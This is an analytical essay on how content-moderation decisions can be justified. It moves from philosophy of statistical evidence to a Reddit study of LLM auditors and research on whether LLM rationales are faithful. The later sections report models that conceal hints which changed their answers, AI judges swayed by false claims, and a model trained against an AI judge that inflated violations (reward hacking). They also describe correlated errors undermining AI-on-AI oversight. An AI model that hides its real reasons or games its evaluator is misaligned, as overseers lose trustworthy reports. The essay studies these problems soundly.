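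Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagined a Mrs Smith who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She cannot see the taxi's colour. Red Cab operates six in ten of the taxis in town that night and Green Cab operates the rest, so the probability that one of Red Cab's taxis caused the accident is 0.6. A civil claim need only be more probable than not to succeed, yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

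The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In Thomson's second case, two men independently fire shotguns at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95, yet convicting him of murder on that basis seems wrong.

Thomson suspects that people want a causal connection between the evidence and the fact in dispute. If a witness thought that Mrs Smith's taxi looked red, the taxi's colour would explain that impression. Red Cab's share of the market has no such connection to the accident. A jury that relied on it might reach a true verdict, but this would be "just luck".

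Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer a test for the same difference. They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. In their example, a bus causes harm, and the evidence against the Blue Bus Company is either a witness who identifies its bus and is right 70% of the time, or the fact that it owns 70% of local buses. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus, but the ownership figures would have been the same.

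The classifier's score passes part of this test. The classifier takes the clip as input, so the score would probably have been lower if the clip had shown the shopkeeper handing the burglar a cup of tea. A platform that removes every video from a channel because 97% of the channel's earlier videos broke the rules would be more like the bus company. Thomson accepts some statistics as individualised evidence. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. So the fact that a score is statistical is not enough reason to reject it.

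The score does worse when the doubt is about what the rule means. If the rule-writers had always meant to exempt self-defence but never told the annotators, the labels and the score would have been the same. So the score changes with the post, but not with what the rule-writers meant. A language model with the policy in its prompt can take an exemption into account, but only if someone writes it down.

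A score may be the better basis for a decision even when it is insensitive. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. One system convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the other relies on less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They call preferring the first a kind of "epistemological fetishism". Suppose, similarly, that reviewers who write careful reasons wrongly remove 3% of acceptable posts, while a classifier wrongly removes 1%. Out of a million acceptable posts, the reviewers would remove 20,000 more than the classifier, and their better reasoning would be of little use to the users who lost those additional posts.

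Thomson's own argument allows this reply for content moderation. She thinks people need greater assurance as the harm from acting mistakenly rises relative to the harm from failing to act. Wrongly removing one clip does far less harm than wrongly convicting someone of murder. Wrongly banning an account permanently does more harm than wrongly removing a clip, so a platform should require better evidence for a permanent ban.

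Enoch and colleagues find one practical reason to distrust statistical evidence, which they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If 98% of a stadium crowd got in without paying and a court will convict on that figure alone, a person at the gate gains almost nothing by buying a ticket. A platform that removed every video from a bad channel would likewise give its owner no reason to post harmless ones. A classifier leaves users some incentive to comply because they can change what they post, but they need to know what to change. An uploader who knows only the score can't tell that the platform treats "More of this please" as glorification, so they don't know to leave it out.

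Scholars still dispute the exact test. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety, roughly whether a belief could easily have been false. By that standard, a verdict that would change with another random seed is poor evidence even if the classifier is accurate overall. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend the sensitivity account against Pardo and repeat their doubt that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy.

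The reply that the classifier is reliable is convincing in easy cases. If a classifier has a low error rate on videos that set massacres to triumphant music, the platform has good reason to act on its scores, even if each score is evidence about a class of videos.

The puzzle applies differently to undecided cases. Either one of Red Cab's taxis caused Mrs Smith's accident or it didn't, even if nobody can find out. With the shopkeeper's clip, someone could know everything about the video and the uploader's intentions, and the word "glorifies" would still allow either decision. The reply from reliability also fails here, because a reliable process is one that usually gives the right answer, and this clip has no single right answer until someone decides how to read the word.

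### Grounds for an appeal

According to the paper *Record Sufficiency*, the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that being able to explain an algorithmic decision system isn't enough to make it legitimate. Its operators must also be able to justify its decisions, and the people affected must be able to contest them. The paper adds that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that is missing from the record.

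*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. In recourse, by contrast, a person accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know how to get a different one, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

The engineer's explanation helps the uploader with recourse. If "More of this please" raised the score, he can repost the clip without those words. But the explanation gives him no argument that the original caption was acceptable. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly write in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

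The written justification for removal gives the uploader several points to dispute. He could show that the footage comes from a film, or that he posted it before version 12 took effect. If he was quoting a caption to criticise it, he could claim the exception for condemnation. He could also accept every fact and argue that the policy team chose a bad reading of the policy.

A score can also give users something to dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that information about a model's uncertainty can help someone argue against a decision, even though it isn't an explanation. If the clip had scored 0.76 against a threshold of 0.75, the uploader could fairly say that the platform should have asked a person to review it. A score of 0.97 would work against him. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that organisations can manipulate what they tell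 people to make a challenge less likely. A notice that the system was "97% certain" could have that effect, even though the figure has little to do with whether the rule covers self-defence.

A platform can also correct many mistakes without giving reasons, if it lets users ask a moderator to review a post again. This works well for easy cases. When a filter removes a comment because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren", a second person will probably see the error immediately. Naming the rule and the offending passage would help the user decide whether to appeal, but a full justification would add little.

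The button helps much less with the shopkeeper's clip, because a second moderator will probably follow the same guidance. The uploader has to challenge the reading itself, so he needs to know what it is. The demand for contestable reasons is therefore much stronger in undecided cases. But even a complete justification won't help him unless somebody who hears appeals can change the reading or pass the case to someone who can. *Record Sufficiency* makes the same point about records, which are necessary for contesting a decision but don't create a right to contest it or a procedure for doing so.

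### Who chose the reading

Suppose the uploader learns that the platform counts any praise for a violent act as glorification. He may ask why he should accept that reading. A score can't help the platform answer, because the classifier was trained on labels already based on that reading.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, treats a party as accountable when it must justify its conduct to someone and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. He argues that every automated decision system rests on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. Some are about knowledge, such as whether a correlation is a good enough basis for a decision, and others are moral, such as whether it is fair to treat one person according to how other people have behaved. In his example, a bank that uses software to refuse loans may have to defend the origin of its data,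 its error rates and its threshold for refusal.

The bank and the applicant may judge that defence by different standards. Accountability can become a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual views can reject even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns's solution draws on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that people who exercise power over others should justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. He adds that if a decision-maker can say only that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that the justification "fails by default".

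Public reason rules out some readings of "glorifies". For example, a platform could not justify reading the word to cover praise for violence only when the attacker belongs to a particular religion. But public reason seems to allow both readings of the shopkeeper's clip. Reasonable people could accept either a platform that bans all praise for violence or one that bans only praise for cruelty or excessive force.

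Binns argues from what reasonable people could accept, but doesn't say who should choose when several readings of a policy pass that test. The test can be extended to that choice. Users who disagree about vigilantes could still agree that someone responsible for the policy should choose one reading, announce it and apply it to everyone. They would have much less reason to accept a choice that came from the habits of whichever annotators labeled the training data.

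No policy team can rule on every kind of clip, and organisations routinely delegate decisions, so a platform could argue with some reason that its policy team authorised the result when it approved the classifier. But delegation normally means that somebody knows there is a choice to make and has permission to make it. Annotators who apply "glorifies" may believe they are reporting what the word already means. Each labels one clip at a time, and perhaps nobody notices that the labels add up to a policy on self-defence.

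The policy team can give the platform the missing authority afterwards. It could examine a sample of the vigilante clips that the classifier removes, decide that it wants such clips removed, and adopt the broad reading as its own. This would not change the clip's score of 0.97.

A more transparent model would not solve the problem. Suppose the platform replaced its neural network with a short list of conditions that anyone could follow, and one of them was "caption approves of a violent act". The uploader could then see exactly why his clip was removed, but he could still ask who had decided that approval was enough to remove it.

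Authority matters here because the two readings lead to different outcomes. A video of a massacre set to triumphant music comes down under either reading, so the platform doesn't need to establish who chose between them before removing it. A case is easy when every plausible reading of the rule leads to the same outcome. If the outcome depends on the reading, the case is undecided, and the platform can't justify its decision without showing that someone with authority chose the reading it applied.

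### How much justification each decision needs

Huang (2025), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, bases his framework on a similar division. He argues that platforms should handle easy cases accurately, quickly and transparently, and that hard cases call for reasoned justification and a chance for users to take part in the process. He counts vague rules as one of four things that make a case hard, along with complicated facts, several competing rules, and a conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose or moral principles. His example of vagueness is an Oversight Board decision about a post that Meta removed over a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The Board found that Meta's rule gave no examples of what counted as "support" or "praise".

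Huang doubts that accuracy is a meaningful goal in hard cases, because researchers measure it against human decisions and people disagree. He notes that 26 of the 43 free-speech cases the US Supreme Court decided over two decades included a dissent. This supports his point about disagreement, but we can't use it to estimate how common hard cases are on a platform, because courts of final appeal mostly hear cases that have already divided lawyers.

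Huang's framework requires little individual reasoning from platforms in easy cases, perhaps slightly too little. Huang cites research in which users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. Those users may have differed in other ways, but a sentence naming the rule takes little effort to add and may teach people how to follow it.

Sorting easy cases from hard ones is a more serious difficulty. Huang acknowledges that it can be hard and expects language models to help, but the models Lu and colleagues tested were much worse than human experts at recognising when missing context left a case open. A confidence score alone can't sort the cases either, since the shopkeeper's clip would count as easy at 0.97. If a platform gives reasons only in cases its software marks as hard, some of the people who most need reasons won't get any.

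The legal scholar Evelyn Douek questions the focus on individual decisions. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she describes a shift away from "posts-as-trumps" and towards balancing interests across a whole system. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that it is a mistake to picture moderation as a court hearing one case after another. She calls moderation at platform scale "mass speech administration" and argues that giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre". She wants lawmakers to concentrate on the decisions platforms make before any particular post arrives.

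The scale of automated moderation supports her view. At two minutes each, checking a written justification for every one of TikTok's 178 million automated removals in the first quarter of 2026 would take about 5.9 million hours, or some 11,400 people working full time for the quarter. A language model could write the justifications cheaply, but someone would still have to check whether they were any good.

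A justification for a single removal also cannot reveal faults that appear only across many decisions. Huang, drawing on Douek's idea, asks platforms to consider whether their decisions are consistent and predictable and whether their errors fall fairly on different groups. He writes that a system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be troubling if most of its errors affected LGBTQ people or racial minorities.

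For easy cases, Douek's approach can replace most individual justification. A platform that publishes its error rates, defends its threshold and corrects obvious mistakes on appeal has given users most of what they can reasonably ask for. Publishing an error rate isn't enough for the shopkeeper's clip, because someone has to choose an interpretation of the policy before anyone can count the errors.

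Choosing a reading is one of the upstream decisions that Douek wants lawmakers to examine. It can also greatly reduce the work of writing individual justifications. The rule, its version, the reading, the authority for that reading and the list of exceptions can be the same for every vigilante clip, so the policy team needs to write them only once. For each new clip, the platform has to add the relevant facts, show how they lead to the outcome, check the exceptions and answer the best case for the other side.

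Once the policy team has chosen a reading, many later clips become easy cases. If the reading exempts self-defence, a clip of one blow that stops a burglary stays up, and a clip of a crowd beating a burglar who has already surrendered comes down. The platform can rely on scores again for most such clips if it has first relabelled the training examples and checked the classifier's errors under the new reading.

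## Checking whether a decision follows from the rules

The justification for removing the shopkeeper's clip depends on the claim that the removal follows from the rule under a stated reading. An outsider can test that claim, but most evaluations of moderation software instead count how often the software's decision matches a moderator's, even though moderators sometimes overrule one another, as Alipour and colleagues found.

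In April 2026, two researchers at Reddit proposed evaluating each decision against the written rules instead. In their method, a language model called the audit model judges whether a proposed decision could be derived from the rules. It doesn't moderate the post itself. The researchers ran the audit offline on more than 193,000 Reddit moderation decisions, so it didn't remove or restore any posts.

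### The steps of an audit

The audit model receives the post, the rules, a collection of precedents and a proposed decision to approve or remove the post. The rules include Reddit's platform-wide policies and the subreddit's own. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the audit model, partly because it was cheap enough to run hundreds of thousands of times.

The prompt requires the model to fill in four fields in a fixed order:

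1. The citation names the rule that bears on the decision.
2. The precedent weight is high, medium or low.
3. The inverse check is a yes-or-no answer to whether the rules would also support the opposite decision.
4. The defensibility level is the overall result.

The model also writes out a chain of reasoning before the inverse check. Because the level comes last, it depends partly on the rule the model has just cited and on its answer to the inverse check.

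There are three levels, which apply to the report's earlier examples as follows.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly defensible | The rules support this decision and exclude the opposite one | Removing a massacre video set to triumphant music |
| Plausibly defensible | The rules support this decision but could also support the opposite one | Removing the shopkeeper's clip, or leaving it up |
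| Indefensible | Nobody could derive this decision from the rules | Removing a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren" |

A decision's level can change when the rule-writers add text to the policy. If they added the broad reading of "glorifies", removing the shopkeeper's clip would become robustly defensible and leaving it up would become indefensible. Adding the narrow reading would reverse those levels. An audit covers only the rules given to the audit model. If the exemption for self-defence exists only in unpublished guidance that the model wasn't given, the model may approve a removal that the guidance forbids.

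The researchers summarise the results for a group of N decisions in two indices:

Defensibility Index = (number of robustly or plausibly defensible decisions) / N

Ambiguity Index = (number of decisions with "yes" on the inverse check) / N

A high Defensibility Index can come from careful moderation or from loose rules. If a subreddit's only rule were "Remove bad posts", a moderator could defend almost any removal, and the index would approach 100%. The Ambiguity Index should reveal this, because the same rule would also support leaving most of those posts up.

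### Why the index is so much higher than F1

On a random sample of about 27,000 decisions from 398 communities, the audited moderation model had an F1 score of 45.7% against human moderators' decisions and a Defensibility Index of 92.3%. About 80% of its false negatives, posts it approved but human moderators had removed, were defensible under the rules. The audit also found decisions that agreed with the human moderators but were indefensible, at a rate of about 6%.

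The researchers take the 46.6-percentage-point difference as evidence that agreement with human labels greatly understates how well the model follows the rules. But F1 measures performance on removals, while the Defensibility Index covers every decision, and most posts on a typical forum are acceptable.

Suppose moderators and a model each remove 700 of 10,000 posts, but their removals overlap on only 320. The F1 score is 320/700, or 45.7%. They also agree on leaving up 8,920 posts, so they agree on 92.4% of all decisions. These figures differ by 46.7 points, even though neither depends on what the rules allow. The study's gap may be partly due to defensible disagreement, but comparing F1 with the index can't show how much. A fairer comparison would use the index for removals alone, or compare the overall index with overall agreement.

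The index also favours approvals. A removal is defensible only if the audit model finds a rule that authorises it, whereas an approval is defensible if the post doesn't clearly break a rule. Every false negative is an approval, so many will count as defensible by default. Still, 80% of them were defensible, which suggests that only about a fifth were clear failures to enforce the rules. The moderators weren't necessarily wrong to remove the posts whose approval was defensible, since removal may have been defensible too. They may also have had information that the audit model lacked, such as the user's history in the community.

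Auditing a system that approves every post would show how much of the score comes from approving by default. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a similar comparison for AI agents that have to follow a written policy. Always answering "compliant" scored 0.688 for agreement with human judgements, higher than any of the automated evaluators, which scored from 0.595 to 0.672. If approving everything on Reddit produced a Defensibility Index of 90%, we could learn little about the moderation model from a result of 92.3%.

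The 6% figure is better evidence against relying on agreement with human decisions. A moderation model can match a human decision because both made the same mistake, or because the model has learned an unwritten local custom. In either case, a user who reads the rules will find no basis for the decision. The audit model may have misjudged some of these cases, so the researchers would need people to check a sample before treating 6% as the true rate.

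### Mistakes that count as ambiguity

The Ambiguity Index for the random sample was about 22%, but this can't be read as the share of decisions the rules left open. The inverse check, which asks whether the rules support the opposite decision, also produces a "yes" for many decisions that are simply wrong. For example, the rules plainly support leaving up the "entrenched" comment, so the correct answer to the inverse check on its removal is "yes", even though the case is not ambiguous.

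The audit model returned "yes" for 86% to 90% of indefensible decisions. The table below estimates how much these decisions add to the index. It uses the midpoints of the study's ranges, with the shares for the two defensible levels set to reproduce the overall result.

| Level | Approximate share of decisions | "Yes" on the inverse check | Contribution to the Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustly defensible | 69% | 2% | 1.6 points |
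| Plausibly defensible | 23% | 60% | 13.8 points |
| Indefensible | 7.7% | 88% | 6.8 points |
| All decisions | 100% | | 22.2 points |

Indefensible decisions therefore account for about 30% of the measured ambiguity. The index also misses some real ambiguity. By definition, the rules could support either outcome for plausibly defensible decisions, but the audit model output "no" for about 40% of them. These make up roughly 9% of all decisions.

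The two errors nearly cancel out, which makes the overall figure look more reliable than it is. About 23% of decisions were plausibly defensible and 22% received a "yes", but these are often different decisions. If a platform sent every post with a "yes" to its rule-writers, nearly a third of those posts would need a correction rather than a clearer rule. The share of plausibly defensible decisions would be a better measure of ambiguity.

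### Measuring how settled the audit is

The moderation system's stated confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 both when it agreed with people and when it didn't. The researchers therefore built another signal, the Probabilistic Defensibility Signal, from the probabilities that the audit model assigns to its own answers. It needs no second run, because the model calculates these probabilities while it writes the audit.

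The signal, S, combines three quantities:

S = exp(0.629 × ln p_level − 0.011 × H − 0.360 × p_yes)

Here p_level is the probability the model assigns to its most likely level, and p_yes is the probability of "yes" on the inverse check. H is the entropy of the precedent weight, which is 0 if high, medium or low has all the probability and about 1.6 if the three are equally likely. The researchers chose the three weights by fitting S to predict whether the audit model would classify a decision as defensible. The fitted weight on H is so small that uncertainty about precedents barely affects S.

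Suppose the audit model gives "robustly defensible" a probability of 0.98 for the removal of the massacre video. If p_yes is 0.05 and H is 0.2, S is about 0.97. For the shopkeeper's clip, the model might give "plausibly defensible" a probability of 0.80, with a p_yes of 0.9 and an H of 1. S would then be about 0.62, and the platform could send the clip to a person.

The formula has a weakness, because p_level is high whenever the model is sure of a level, whichever level it is. If the audit model is certain that a decision is indefensible and that the rules support the opposite one, S is still about 0.70. On the random sample, S averaged about 0.71 for indefensible decisions and 0.90 for defensible ones. A platform that read S as the probability that a decision is defensible would greatly overestimate that probability for indefensible decisions, the ones it most needs to catch. It should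 read the level first and use S only to find uncertain results within that level.

The researchers report that the signal is well calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 0.042 and 0.057 on decisions they hadn't used to set the weights. This is a weak test when 92% of decisions are defensible, because giving every decision a score of 0.92 would produce an error close to zero without telling any of them apart. The researchers must also have used another version of the signal, since the published formula can't produce a value below about 0.34 and they report an average of 0.002 for one group of test cases.

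To study stability, the researchers audited 100 contested decisions 1,000 times at each of four temperatures, settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. They report that at the lowest temperature, the model's reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half the cases, while the actions never changed. This contrast is meaningless because the actions, 84 approvals and 16 removals, were part of the input, and the audit model could not change them.

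In 44 of the 100 cases, the audit model called the same decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs, so a single run is poor evidence about a contested post. These cases were unusually difficult, but they are the ones a platform most needs to audit.

The researchers attribute this instability mainly to unclear rules. At the lowest temperature, S varied 1.63 times as much in cases they had previously identified as unstable as in stable ones, and 1.52 times as much at the highest. They argue that the ratio would fall towards 1 if random word choice were the main cause. Their result suggests that the same cases remain difficult across temperatures, but the difficulty may come from the model. For example, the model may not understand a community's slang, and rewriting the rules wouldn't help with that.

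### Limiting automation to clearer rules

The researchers use the two indices to decide where software may act without a person. A community qualifies if it has at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. Moderators would handle decisions in all other communities.

In the data for this test, 270 communities had enough decisions. The researchers divided them into three groups.

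| Description | Communities | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible decisions under clear rules | 165 | 96.8% | 7.0% |
| Mostly defensible decisions under unclear rules | 65 | 92.2% | 23.0% |
| Many indefensible decisions | 40 | 67.7% | 36.0% |

The middle row describes communities such as a forum that has many vigilante clips but no policy on self-defence. A better model wouldn't solve their problem, because most decisions already follow from the rules and the rules permit too many outcomes. The gate is useful because an accuracy target alone wouldn't distinguish these communities from those in the last row.

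Communities that passed the gate accounted for 78.6% of decisions. The rate of indefensible decisions was 5.66% without the gate and 2.72% among the decisions that passed. The study's reported reduction in risk is 64.9%, but these rates give a reduction of 52%, calculated as (5.66 − 2.72)/5.66.

The higher figure probably measures the fall in the number of indefensible decisions the software makes, which is partly due to the software making fewer decisions overall. Multiplying the share of communities admitted in the study by the rate of indefensible decisions in those communities gives a result 64.9% below the starting rate of about 6.1%. The same calculation reproduces the study's figures for a looser gate (57.1%) and a stricter one (75.7%). Part of the reduction requires no skill in choosing communities, because handing 21.4% of decisions to people at random would cut the software's indefensible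 decisions by about the same percentage.

Even the 52% may be too high for future decisions. The researchers appear to have measured the improvement on the same decisions they used to select communities, and some communities will have passed by luck. If 15% of a community's decisions are indefensible in the long run, a sample of 25 decisions has about a one-in-four chance of containing two or fewer indefensible ones, which is few enough to meet the Defensibility Index requirement. Testing the selected communities on later decisions would remove the effect of this luck.

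Reddit has since expanded Rules Hub, a live system that uses language models to judge whether posts violate the "intent" of a subreddit's rules (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. According to Reddit's description in Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules to enforce automatically and whether suspected violations are sent to a queue or removed, and they can preview the effects first. No public evidence connects Rules Hub with the audit or its gate, so the study's results shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well the tool works.

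### Using one language model to check another

A critic could call the audit circular. The audit model is also a language model, and it may label a decision defensible because it would have made the same decision. On the set used to fit the stability signal, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the moderator and the auditor.

Using a different model would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make similar mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and warned that this could lead models to judge one another more favourably.

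The researchers offer four answers to the charge of circularity. The first is that the Defensibility Index is high, and they argue that it would be low if the audit model merely preferred the moderation model's output. This is backwards, since a biased auditor would approve more of the decisions it preferred and raise the index. A high index is therefore as consistent with the bias that critics suspect as it is with a fair audit.

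The second answer is a comparison with human judgement. In a survey, 121 people rated how defensible 30 decisions were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the audit's results. This is the best of the four answers because the people didn't see the audit model's assessments. With only 30 cases, though, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show whether the model and people use the same threshold for accepting a decision, because the model could accept twice as many decisions as people did and still rank them in much the same order.

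Such errors can be large, as a study of a different task shows. *PROBE* (2026) compared an AI judge with people on 207 cases about whether AI agents had followed a policy. The human annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other, but they found violations in 20% of cases, while the judge found them in 77%. The judge agreed with the people in only about 40% of cases. Reddit's audit might err in the other direction, since it rejects few decisions. Readers can't tell unless the researchers publish how often people and the audit model assign the same level.

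Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, because reviewers often disagree. In the Bluesky study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, reviewers agreed on which model had the better policy support in 60% of the conflicts over rudeness, but agreed on which model made the better decision in only 40%. People may therefore find it easier to judge whether the rules support a decision than whether the decision is right, at least for some policies, although agreement on both questions was low across all the conflicts.

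The third answer is that measured ambiguity fell by 10.8 percentage points when the same audit model received fuller versions of one community's rules. The researchers argue that it would have stayed the same if the model's preferences were driving the result. The experiment shows that the model uses the rules, but models also respond to changes in wording that don't change the meaning.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured that effect on models that judge whether AI agents behaved safely. They rewrote policies by changing the grammar, replacing words with synonyms or moving exceptions, and had three annotators confirm that the meaning was the same. They also ran each original prompt several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Moving exceptions had the largest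 effect on three of the four main models, which is worrying for a policy whose self-defence exemption might appear in a separate section.

Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes after the rewrites, so the problem may be smaller in stronger systems, though 31% of the changes it did make were still unreasonable. Weng and colleagues also found that making a policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always towards "safe", so the models were responding to the policy's meaning as well as its wording. Reddit's result probably reflects both, and an experiment that added the same amount of irrelevant text to the rules would help to separate them.

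The fourth answer is that decisions with a "yes" on the inverse check also have less stable signals. The signal includes the probability of that same "yes", so this agreement isn't independent evidence. The researchers also report a correlation of up to 0.59 between the answer and its probability, which mainly shows that the model tends to give the answer to which it assigns a high probability. On 199 expert-labelled decisions, the correlation was only 0.19.

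Showing the audit model the proposed decision might also sway its judgment. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that checked whether a database migration had worked. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but one had been falsely told that an expert had found a problem, and it judged the migration a failure. Reddit's researchers have some evidence that the audit model does not simply defer to the decision it is shown. When they reversed the action in 123 cases, their checks caught 115 of the reversals. However, some decisions still passed the audit even though their citations did not support them.

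The model may also misunderstand how the rules fit together. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the best model scored 69.3 out of 100 at identifying which rules applied to a post, compared with 91.2 for human experts. The best model scored 64.8 at identifying how rules affect one another, compared with 86.7 for the experts. Models handled rules about visible content better than exceptions that depend on a user's purpose. An audit of the shopkeeper's clip could therefore cite the correct ban and still misapply an exemption for defending someone.

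### Using the audit on contested posts

A platform can reduce its dependence on the audit model by checking the simplest rules with ordinary software. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends turning each policy clause into a condition that a program can test, and separating out the parts that need interpretation. A program can check whether a post exceeds a length limit or was uploaded before a rule took effect, but the language model or a person would still have to judge whether a caption glorifies violence.

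A platform should also avoid rewarding its moderation model for scoring well with the audit model. In *PROBE*, researchers trained a model to get AI agents to violate policies, with an AI judge providing the reward. For one type of violation, the judge's count rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed software check confirmed none of them. A moderation model rewarded for a high Defensibility Index could similarly learn to write citations that pass the audit without following the rules more closely.

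For the shopkeeper's clip, the platform could audit the decisions to remove it and to leave it up separately, several times each, so that it doesn't have to rely on the inverse check. If the audit model usually finds both decisions defensible, the platform should send the clip to someone with authority over the policy, even though the classifier scored it 0.97. If the model finds only removal defensible, a reviewer can look for the sentence in the policy that rules out leaving the clip up. The rule in the running example contains no such sentence, so the audit model would have supplied its own reading of "glorifies".

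## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision

An audit can show that removing the shopkeeper's clip follows from the rule under some reading, but it can't show why the moderation model removed it. Suppose the model's rationale is "The caption praises a violent act and asks for more", but the model would have kept the clip if the shop had looked more expensive. The rationale is valid under a broad reading of "glorifies", but it omits the shop's appearance, which affected the decision.

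Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its output, whether or not any rule supports it.

Some ways of producing rationales make unfaithful reasons likely. If a model is prompted to give its verdict first, it writes its reasons after the outcome is fixed. When a classifier makes the decision and a language model writes the notice, the language model has no access to the classifier's internal workings, so its reasons are guesses.

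Training can have a similar effect. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a guardrail, a model that checks conversations against a policy. The researchers gave a larger model the correct verdicts and had it write the rationales for the guardrail's training data. *ConsisGuard* (2026) uses the same method and keeps only the rationales that a judge model finds valid, meaning that they apply the policy properly and support the verdict. A model trained this way learns to write a good case for an answer, but that case may not reflect how it reached the answer.

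### Measuring faithfulness

In early experiments, researchers planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering. In another of the team's tests, summarised in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), models often gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype.

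*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, instead cut the model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the steps that were removed or changed. How much models relied on their reasoning varied widely between tasks, and the researchers suspected that larger models might rely on it less because they could often answer without it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied both tests and found that models relied more on their reasoning when they answered a series of smaller questions. A platform could similarly ask the model separately whether the clip shows violence, whether the caption approves of it and whether the force stopped a crime.

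In "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and, when the hint changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a detailed rationale isn't a sign that the stated reasons produced the decision.

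Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A platform that keeps only the final answer may therefore discard the best evidence of what influenced the verdict.

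These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models for cases without a keyword match raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7% as faithful when asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The methods differed most on hints in which someone suggested an answer, where the panel method counted 97.3% as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%. Much of that gap comes from reasoning that mentions a hint without presenting it as a reason. The difference between Anthropic's 25% and Young's 89.9% therefore can't show how much models have improved.

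Planted hints are an artificial influence, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not always faithful.

### Evidence from tasks with written rules

In moderation, a more pressing doubt is whether the verdict depended on the policy at all. Li and colleagues took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the prompt and ran the model again. Nothing in the remaining policy prohibited the content, so the new verdict should have been "safe". They also reordered the rules, which should not have affected the verdict.

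| Model | Changed to "safe" after the deletion | Same verdict after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 87% |

DynaGuard, a specialist model trained to apply whatever policy it receives, did worst on the deletion test. Li and colleagues conclude that this training weakened its ability to reason about policies, but one model is weak evidence for that. The deletion rates would be easier to interpret if they covered only content that each model had flagged before the deletion. Otherwise, a model that labels everything safe would pass. This matters for Qwen3-4B, whose F1 without reasoning was only 0.27 even with the full policy.

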